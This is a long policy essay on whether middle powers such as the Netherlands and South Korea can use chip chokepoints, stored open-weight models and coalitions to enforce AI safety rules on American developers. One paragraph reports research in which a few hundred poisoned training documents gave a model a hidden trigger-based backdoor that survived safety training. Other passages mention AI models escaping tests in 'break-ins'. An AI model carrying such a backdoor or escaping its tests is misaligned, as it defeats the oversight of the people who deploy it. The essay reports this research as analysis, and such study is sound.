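The best evidence on how a chokepoint works in practice comes from Dylan's essay *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which previews a longer paper. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who used to lead policy work at AISI, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in talks about ASML's sales to China and coded their answers by theme. The essay treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if even ASML gave the Dutch government no leverage, weaker chokepoints probably wouldn't give governments any either.

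The talks concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older type than EUV. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. The United States and the Netherlands reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023, and the Dutch required licences for the best DUV machines from that June. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to less advanced ASML models, using the zero threshold. The Dutch adopted matching rules in September 2024, which removed the need for the American ones.

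Some of this looks like the result of Dutch influence. The US government hurt American equipment makers first, and a senior commerce official publicly described that as a "down payment" to win allies' cooperation. ASML also had time to ship many machines, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

The interviews suggest otherwise. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a concession won by stalling. The Dutch revoked licences for some of the machines soon after Washington learned how many ASML was shipping. Several former American officials regretted not pushing harder, and one called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". They had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they worried that allies would design American parts out of their machines. No former American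 official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

Dylan's explanation is that ASML depends on American technology "all the way down", so that stopping EUV deliveries would be mutual destruction at best. Real leverage would need three conditions:

- The middle power controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing it would cost the leading power more than the middle power.
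- The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

The Netherlands clearly met only the first.

Dylan's finding about American fears is hard to dismiss, because former officials have little reason to hide that they once worried about the Dutch. But the Netherlands never threatened to stop supplying the United States and its chipmakers, so the case cannot show what would have happened if it had. Washington wanted ASML to stop selling to China, which American law can bring about on its own. A Dutch threat to cut off American supplies would have been a different contest, and it would have been over EUV machines, which only ASML makes, rather than DUV machines, where ASML competes with Nikon. The Dutch also had little reason to risk a fight, since they partly shared the American concern about China.

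Demand has also changed since then. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that ASML's sales reached a record €11.7bn in the third quarter of 2026, and that it expected China to provide only about 20% of the year's total. A halt would cost both American AI companies and ASML more now than in 2023.

### Other times a middle power tried

Japan used this kind of chokepoint in July 2019, when it tightened exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other chip materials. South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War, and Japan objected, though it officially justified the controls on security grounds. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, getting some photoresist from Belgium and developing domestic suppliers of other materials. Japan lifted the controls in March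 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to pay the victims from a South Korean fund. Japan got much of what it wanted, but only after almost four years and a change of government in South Korea, so the controls probably contributed little to the outcome.

In September 2025, the Netherlands took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner. China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers on several continents ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China had begun to let exports resume. Nexperia's chips cost only a few cents each, yet carmakers could not do without them for a month. This somewhat supports the idea that a small supplier can cause great damage, but in this case China, the larger power, used that leverage.

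The MATCH Act is testing the Dutch again. The foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026)). So far the government has relied on persuasion. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June. In December, members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions would weaken America's own technological lead (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal. If the bill passes, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by a Chinese state newspaper (Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026)). None of these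 reports describes a threat to hold back EUV machines.

Persuasion may be enough. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and needed changes that might take until next year. Nothing connects Gallego's doubts to the Dutch campaign. But if Congress does narrow the bill, the Dutch will have gained more by arguing well as a reasonable ally than they ever gained from ASML's monopoly.

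Allies have also jointly defied this sort of American rule. In 1982 Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would provoke as much resistance, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while chip machines for China matter mainly to a few companies.

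### Leverage for keeping access

Many writers still think chokepoints are a middle power's best asset. In an essay from early 2025, Leicht advised middle powers not to build frontier models and to look instead for what becomes scarce as intelligence gets cheaper. That might be chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robots or factory capacity. In Leicht's view, a country with enough of it could trade it for computing power, models and protection, and should do so early because the terms will get worse. Chatham House made a similar case for specialising in one part of the supply chain, with ASML as its example.

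Leicht's strongest argument is that allies with many factories would help the United States a lot in a close race with China if AI made each factory several times as productive. Germany and Japan could then offer manufacturing capacity that the United States can't quickly build at home. This would give Washington a reason to keep supplying them with compute and models even if nobody threatened an embargo. The argument would weaken if the race stopped being close.

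In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Caffarra (2026) rejects this sort of bargain. She was answering a later essay by Leicht in which, by her account, America builds the models and Europe supplies the factories. She argues that profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, and that a manufacturer has none left once it has connected an American model to its designs, contracts and production lines and runs it on an American cloud. The developer can then raise its price or use what it has learned, and no contract will prevent this for long. She says Europe had the same hopes of fair terms when its businesses came to depend on American search engines and app stores.

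They disagree partly about how hard it is to change models. Caffarra says factories will lose the ability to switch, which is more likely for one that has spent five years adapting its machines to a single supplier than for one that can move to an open-weight model over a weekend. Sim and colleagues point out that software for switching between models already exists, which suggests that a careful buyer can avoid being locked in, at some expense. But Caffarra is surely right that deep integration strengthens the developer's position unless the buyer stays able to switch. Her argument doesn't count against ASML's leverage, because ASML's customers have no alternative supplier.

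Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the value of a chokepoint depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. In their "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the means and the motive to ration its best models. A country's place in the supply chain might then be the only thing that keeps it supplied. In the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slower, the gap is smaller, or both. Leverage is useful in almost all of them, but less so.

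Chokepoint World would also be the hardest scenario in which to use the leverage. The larger the gap, the more a middle power loses when Washington withdraws a model, which makes Dylan's third condition harder to meet. But computing power drives progress in that scenario, so a shortage of Dutch machines or Korean memory would set American developers back badly. Both threats are therefore stronger there, but the American one still takes effect sooner.

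Few countries control a chokepoint they could use as leverage. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to gain control of one on its own, even with ambitious reform. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American models by pooling capabilities with other middle powers.

### Leverage for enforcing a safety rule

Suppose that, after the July 2026 break-ins, a middle power threatened to withhold chip inputs until American developers stopped testing hacking models on internet-connected systems.

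In the Netherlands, a threat to withhold exports would come from the trade ministry, which licenses ASML's sales abroad. Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament in June that EU law governs these decisions. Officials judge each application on its merits, treat all countries alike and give most weight to national security. Sjoerdsma could argue that escaped models endanger Dutch security, but he would then have to explain why a careless test in California justifies blocking a machine meant for a Taiwanese factory. The AI Office, which polices the developers, has no say over ASML's licences.

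South Korea is a better candidate because one government has both an AI law and authority over a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, memory. A threat to withhold memory would considerably strengthen the AI Basic Act, whose maximum fine is $20,000. But the Nvidia chips that South Korea's own data centres need use the same memory, and if the government carried out the threat, the country's two largest chipmakers would lose some of the best sales in their history.

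No supplier could aim the threat at one developer, either, because memory and lithography machines are used to make chips that cloud companies rent to many customers. If Seoul stopped supplying Google and Amazon to punish Anthropic, it would also punish developers that had obeyed. Those developers would have no reason to keep obeying, though they might press Anthropic to give in. Lutnick could name the customers he favoured in his second letter in June, but a supplier can't do that with an embargo on memory.

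The choice of demand matters as much, because a state has to know when to stop.

| Demand | How the state would see compliance | How long the threat must last |
|---|---|---|
| Restore access to a model | Its own users can log in | Until access returns |
| Let official testers examine a model before release | The testers have the model or they don't | Until each release |
| Halt a training run | Inspectors, or chips that report their workload | Months |
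| Run internal tests more safely | Records and staff that the developer controls | Indefinitely |

Chokepoints suit the first demand, the one Leicht and Carnegie mostly have in mind, because meeting it takes a single act by one government and everyone can see whether that act has happened. The last demand is closest to what a safety regulator wants, but it is harder to enforce. A developer could promise safer tests, receive its chips and resume its old practices, and the middle power might not find out until the next break-in. Any serious attempt to enforce this demand would therefore have to start by demanding access for inspectors.

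Even that might not be worth the cost. If ASML stopped deliveries to everyone outside China for three months, it would risk roughly €9bn of sales, based on its latest quarter. It would not lose all of that, because customers would still want the machines afterwards. But the biggest fine in the earlier example of a developer with $60bn in turnover was $1.8bn, so the Dutch would be risking several times the value of the penalty to back up somebody else's rule.

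Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He also rejects wider plans to use middle powers to force safety concessions out of Washington. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose that middle powers threaten critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the organisations are honest about the force needed, but that each participant would gain a lot by deserting the others and the plan offers no way to back down. He expects some governments to consider a last-ditch embargo if AI leaves them poor or defenceless. Those governments would be trying to save themselves, and a safety rule might be one of the first things they traded away.

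A chokepoint could help a regulator more modestly, by making retaliation less likely. In the earlier bargaining example, a state would enforce its rule only if the chance of a $5bn retaliation was below 20%. Suppose the chance is 30%, and the prospect of delays to Dutch machines lowers it to 15%. The expected loss then falls from $1.5bn to $750m, less than the $1bn of harm that enforcement averts, so the fine becomes worth imposing. The threat need not be tied to AI safety. The only condition is that Washington not interfere with the country's chips and models, and anyone can see whether Washington has met it.

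This resembles what Sim and colleagues call "leverage as deterrence", a reserve power that a country keeps within an alliance and rarely uses. They warn that using a chokepoint too often encourages customers to build a substitute. The threat would work only if American officials believed it, and Dylan's interviews suggest that they didn't consider it in 2023. But they had not then tried to cut an ally off from AI, and a Dutch government facing that might accept risks it would never take over sales to China. It would be harder to persuade the Dutch to take the same risks over a fine imposed by the Commission, on behalf of 26 other countries with no ASML to lose.

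## What a state can run if access is withdrawn

Holding back Dutch machines would help a regulator by making American retaliation less likely. A state can also reduce the damage retaliation would do. In the example above, a fine averts $1bn of harm and retaliation costs $5bn, so a 30% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of $1.5bn, which is enough to deter the regulator. If the country had substitutes for American AI that cut the damage to $2bn, the expected loss would fall to $600m and the regulator could go ahead. The government could pay up to $400m for the substitutes and still gain from the fine. But substitutes help only against a cut-off, not against tariffs.

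The costs below are orders of magnitude, and the dollar figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Fallback | Rough cost | What Washington could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | Some duplicated fees and testing | Every American supplier at once |
| A foreign closed model hosted at home | Varies with the deal | Updates, and perhaps permission to run it |
| An open-weight model on domestic chips | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips |
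| A national version of an open-weight model | Under $10m for each model, plus chips to run it | New chips |
| A frontier model trained at home | $1bn–3bn for one model by late 2027, plus the data centre | New chips |

### How far behind open-weight models are

The most useful of these fallbacks use open-weight models, so their value depends on how much worse those models are than the closed ones a country might lose. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other measurements, most of them listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, show longer lags for particular skills.

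| Date | Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI rated the overall ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, equal to that of a closed model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. AISI thought the gap in hacking ability was closing, because its internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't continue that trend, though it comes from different tests. It seems safest to assume that the lag is about six months and isn't clearly growing or shrinking.

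A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters would hardly notice if its model were six months behind the newest. A power company would notice more if the people attacking its network still had the newest closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". If progress speeds up, a six-month lag will also mean a larger gap in ability.

### Running a model and training one

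Woodward and Rogoyski think many states can afford to control inference, but that no state outside the United States and China is on course to be able to train frontier models. To control inference, a state needs a copy of the model's weights, enough chips to run the model, and staff who can operate it under national law.

The chips are the main expense. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and answering questions takes more memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3bn–5bn, and at that rate 64 chips cost $2m–3m. $100m would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips, enough for 30 to 50 copies of the model. That might serve the main ministries, hospitals and grid operators, but not every household and office that now uses ChatGPT.

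Training a frontier model is different because the final training run has become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A state would also need experienced researchers, whom it could not hire in large enough numbers, and know-how that the leading laboratories have built up over years. A determined state can still match the previous year's models, because catching up keeps getting cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026.

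South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch, shows the scale a middle power can manage. CNAS reports that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for 73 days, and that the model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold at which South Korea's own law imposes safety duties.

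CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that about 40% of government-backed model projects now train models from scratch, and that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. A country that only wants a capable fallback would do better to download a foreign model. The stronger reason to train one at home is to build a team that can repair foreign models.

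Europe could train something larger, but its plans are small by American standards. Brookings reports that in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10bn of public money and at least €20bn of private investment. Together that is about $35bn, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40bn.

### The compute that middle powers have

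Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute and will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It expects almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, but Europe's share would still be only slightly above 5% because the rest of the world is building too. India's national programme started with roughly 34,000 chips, according to ORF Middle East. SpaceX's Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much.

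These amounts are far too small to compete in developing frontier models but large enough to run an open-weight model for essential services. But researchers and companies already use the public machines, and American cloud companies own many of the private ones. A government that counts on 2,000 chips in an emergency needs to own them or have a legal right to take them over.

Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to restrict a continent's access to models if it had a meaningful share of the world's compute. That depends on who owns the chips. An American company with a large data centre in Portugal has a reason to lobby Washington on Portugal's behalf, but Washington could then cut off Portugal's access to the data centre as well as to models.

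### Several suppliers, or one that promises to stay

Contracts with several suppliers are the cheapest protection. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two, preferably from different countries, storing an open-weight model at home, and regularly testing the switch between them. In June 2026, buying Fable 5 through a different cloud company did not preserve access, because the order bound Anthropic and customers of all the big platforms lost the model together. A second American developer would not help if Washington ordered both to stop serving a particular country. A Chinese hosted service would remain available under that order, but many governments would refuse to send it their data.

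Australians have been debating whether to seek guarantees of access instead. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia can't afford to develop a frontier model and should concentrate on influencing how the United States shares models with its allies. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* objects that for the most critical systems, "reliance on negotiated access is a risk, not a strategy". The objection is strong, because even if Anthropic had promised Canberra continued access, it could not lawfully have kept that promise on 12 June. A contract can secure notice, help with moving to another product, or perhaps compensation. Only Washington can promise not to order access withdrawn, but its policy on AI exports has changed several times since January 2025.

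Australia might secure more reliable access to compute by bargaining over data centres. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* proposes requiring foreign companies that build data centres there to reserve some capacity for the country. An Australian court can enforce a claim on chips in Sydney, but it can't make a Californian company keep supplying a model. If access ended, engineers could run an open-weight model on the reserved chips. Countries with cheap electricity are in the best position to demand reserved capacity. Chatham House thinks energy could become the main limit on AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they contribute.

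Hosting a closed model inside the country only partly protects a state against losing access. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of them linked to its Stargate data centres. Partners can keep their data in the country and adapt the model to local needs, but they can't inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI can also change its plans, and it has already shelved Stargate UK.

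### What "sovereign" AI products leave in place

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), written for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examined OpenAI's programme and products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It concluded that such products give customers more control over data and daily operations, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers. Smaller companies in Britain, India and elsewhere offer local alternatives, but most of these also rely on Nvidia's chips, American clouds or foreign models.

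They found three kinds of "sovereign" cloud:

- **Run by the American company, with extra controls.** Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it can't read their data. It and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend service in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take that promise as an admission that American law still applies.
- **Run by a local company on American technology.** In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's cloud technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. This arrangement gives much better protection against American demands for data.
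- **Disconnected from the seller's global network.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies use these systems, which should keep working during a cut-off. Some analysts doubt that all of them are as isolated as their sellers suggest.

In a cut-off, the ability to keep the system running matters more than protection against demands for data. Even a domestic data centre depends on outsiders in four ways to keep running, and losing some of these kinds of support would cause harm much sooner than losing others.

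The law of the owner's home country could matter from the first day of a withdrawal, because Washington can order an American owner to stop serving the host government. A local operator would not face conflicting demands from two governments.

Software would be affected next. Installed programs should keep working unless they need regular approval from the seller's servers, but the operator would stop receiving security fixes and support for new models. Nvidia's customers can't easily switch to a rival's chips because they would have to rewrite much of their code. A centre that goes without fixes for long becomes easier to break into, which could put the hospitals its system is meant to protect at risk.

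Losing access to spare parts and new chips would cause problems more slowly. If 5% of the chips in a 2,000-chip centre failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 1,550 would still work after five years. A government can cover that loss by buying extra chips in advance, as Brookings suggests, and this would be among the cheapest precautions. But a stockpile of replacements wouldn't let the country expand its computing capacity, and the country still has to get its first chips. American export controls badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, for example.

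Meinhardt and colleagues worked from public announcements and company documents, which show who owns and operates each system. Only a test could establish how a system would perform in a real cut-off. Their institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. The main finding is unwelcome to those companies, so the funding is unlikely to explain it. The funding might have influenced their advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers, but Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no outside funding, give much the same advice.

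According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the Trump administration offers to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. Partners decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use. This control lets a regulator enforce rules on local use, but it does not protect the country from losing access if the regulator tries to fine the developer.

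### A fallback that nobody can recall

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. CNAS found that Chinese models were largely absent from national projects before 2025 but now appear in those of six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A government choosing a fallback model today on ability alone would probably pick one from Moonshot or Z.ai.

That choice carries safety risks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards do. It seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone with the weights can remove even good safeguards.

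Chinese developers are also harder to punish. DeepSeek told Italy that European law did not apply to it, and a court can seize little from a Chinese laboratory that has little revenue in Europe. Suppose the AI Office fined OpenAI for careless testing, Washington cut off Europe's access, and hospitals switched to GLM-5.2. Europe would have enforced its rule, but its hospitals would then rely on a model whose developer, unlike OpenAI, may not respond to European regulators.

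However, the fallback strengthens the regulator just by being ready, even if it never replaces American models. Its weaker safeguards matter only to the extent that people use it. A state could keep buying from OpenAI and run the Chinese model just enough to know that it works. The practical risk is that a cheap fallback gradually becomes the normal choice.

Defenders of open weights reply that a state can inspect and repair a model it holds. Its engineers can test the model without permission, train it to refuse more requests, add their own classifiers and restrict which systems it can reach. If they find a serious flaw, they can remove the model from every government server the same day, which no regulator can do with a model hosted in California. Chatham House considers dependence on foreign open models significantly better than dependence on closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI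 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's models.

This is a good answer for flaws that engineers can find, but a weaker one for flaws that somebody has hidden. The Strategist's *Australia’s copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* describes research by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data gave a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. Larger models did not need more documents. In separate work by Anthropic, backdoors survived every standard safety technique tried. A ministry can limit the damage by keeping the model away from the internet and from anything it could break, but then the model can't do some of the work that made it valuable.

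Repairing a model also protects only the copies the state runs. Criminals can still use the original, although a ministry's download gives them nothing they didn't already have. Relying on open models may have a more lasting effect on the government's own policy. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A government whose emergency plan depends on the next Chinese release would find it awkward to support a ban on releasing models with such capabilities.

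A state that relies on open-weight models may not get the next release. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosted copy of an open model can be withdrawn as easily as a closed model. A stored copy keeps working but doesn't improve, so one that began four to seven months behind the frontier would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year if the state got no successor.

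## Enforcing rules as a group

A stored model reduces what a country would lose in a dispute with a supplier state, but it gives a developer no extra reason to obey that country's rules. In the earlier example, a rule that cost a developer $600m a year to obey could never work in a market worth $500m. If a second country of the same size adopts the same rule, the developer stands to lose $1bn, but the cost of obeying hardly rises.

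Groups can also share staff. The AI Office has few staff to use its right of access, while Britain's AISI has experienced testers but no such right. In principle, the Commission could appoint British experts for an evaluation and give them access that a developer could not lawfully refuse. Britain and the EU would first have to agree on who could see the results.

Retaliation is easier to bear if members share the losses. In the earlier example, a single state was deterred from imposing its fine by an expected loss of $1.5bn. If five states imposed the same fine, Washington retaliated against one of them, and all five split the damage, each would expect to lose $300m. If they had no agreement to share losses, Washington could punish the most exposed member to deter the others. Under its 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can answer economic pressure on one member with tariffs or other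 restrictions on behalf of all 27.

Members could also combine their chokepoints. Using some would hurt chipmakers quickly and using others would hurt them for a long time, so a joint threat would be harder to wait out than any one country's. But it would be harder to organise, because several governments would have to accept losses at the same time.

### How one offer can break a group

Suppose a developer makes $200m a year in profit from each of five states, and the states agree to shut out any developer that ignores a joint testing rule. Obeying the rule costs the developer $850m a year, but it would lose $1bn if all five shut it out, so it obeys. The rule prevents $300m of harm a year in each state, while pressure from the supplier state costs each of them $100m, so each state gains $200m.

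The supplier state then offers one member early access to new models and a guaranteed chip supply, together worth $350m a year, if it leaves the group.

| | All five hold | One leaves | The other four give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit the developer loses if it defies the rule | $1bn | $800m | 0 |
| Does it obey? | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly gain for the state with the offer | $200m | $350m | $350m |
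| Yearly gain for each other state | $200m | −$100m | 0 |

The member that leaves is $150m better off. The remaining markets no longer justify spending $850m, so the developer stops obeying, and the other four members give up because they would otherwise face the pressure without any benefit. The group's total gain falls from $1bn a year to $350m, all of which goes to the member that left.

The other four could pay the fifth to stay. If each gave $40m, that would more than cover the difference, and they would still be well ahead. But the supplier state can then make the same offer to another member. If all five wanted $350m to stay, they would need $1.75bn from an agreement worth $1bn.

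With a sixth member of the same size, the group's remaining markets would still be worth $1bn if one member left. But every member would also be more tempted to be the one that leaves. A safeguard built into the model protects people everywhere, so a lone leaver would keep protection worth $300m, gain access worth $350m and escape the pressure.

The US already has ways to make such offers. The AI diffusion rule gave some EU members much better access to chips than others, and the "trusted partners" scheme would similarly give selected allies better access to models. Governments that hope for this access have a reason to stay out of a safety coalition, though there is no sign that either measure was designed to break one up.

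The members of a real group would also differ far more than the five in the example. Canada depends much more on exports to the United States than the EU does, and is seeking American investment in computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Meta has committed C$13bn to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2bn of its own. Mark Carney's answer to dependence is "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, which are easier to form but probably also easier to leave.

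Differences in exposure can split a group long after it forms. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, and they had come to see the ban as much more dangerous than Canada did.

The EU has partly solved this problem, because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all members at once. A member such as Latvia could not drop those rules in exchange for an American offer, though it could lobby the Commission to enforce them less strictly.

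### The September call and the Paris declaration

The groups that middle powers have formed around frontier AI are much looser than the EU.

| Arrangement | Inspect a model | Restrict a model | Penalise a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call at the UN, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Only as far as the developer agrees | No | No |
| Technology Stability Board (proposed) | Would evaluate models before release | Not settled | Not settled |
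| Network of national AI institutes | Only through members' own agreements or laws | No | No |

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, signed September's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. The word "mandatory" has little force because the request is addressed to the companies themselves and names no authority that could require the tests. The call also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. It sets no dates, and the signatories make no specific commitments of their own.

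Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, and neither had the two supplier states. The call therefore lacked several of the largest markets among the middle powers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed that week's appeals at the UN but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

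Two developers offered some support at a UN Security Council meeting the next day. Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A developer can sincerely favour verification and still withhold a model when its government asks, as Anthropic seems to have done with Mythos 5.1. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

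Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

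Germany and the European Commission signed in September but are not on the Paris list. The Commission's absence matters most, because no government on the list has comparable powers over developers. The countries with chokepoints also differed in what they signed. The Netherlands signed both documents, Germany only the September one, Japan only the Paris one, and South Korea neither.

The declaration is more demanding of developers than the September call was. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise covers models still in the laboratory, where it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies, but it gives outsiders no right to check the mechanism. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation, but only if it is appropriate and proportionate to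 the risk, and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could probably keep that promise without changing what it already does.

Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment means little where authorities have no such standards. France, Finland and the Netherlands have the AI Act, but Britain relies on voluntary testing and Japan's AI law has no fines. Canada's comprehensive AI bill died in January 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

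Other parts of the declaration could help regulators even though nothing in it is binding. Governments, researchers and developers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. A regulator with few testers of its own could start an inquiry based on another country's published result or an employee's complaint.

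CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. It contains no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments. Official copies also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list it among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy omits it. The Canadian copy may be an earlier draft, and even the fuller text does not specify who would verify what.

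### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Carney suggested in September that the world needed a "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release and that he had discussed it with ministers from the G7 and the G20, which includes China, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

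The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then make those banks hold extra capital. The board cannot fine or inspect banks, but it has influence because the governments that supervise the largest banks are members and usually apply its recommendations. A technology board without the United States and China would lack this source of influence, because its members would not supervise the largest technology companies.

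If the United States sat on the board, developers would have less reason to refuse the board's testers, but American officials could also decide which models the testers saw and when. In June Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). He has also approached China. After he met Xi Jinping in November, the Canadian government said the two would strengthen cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

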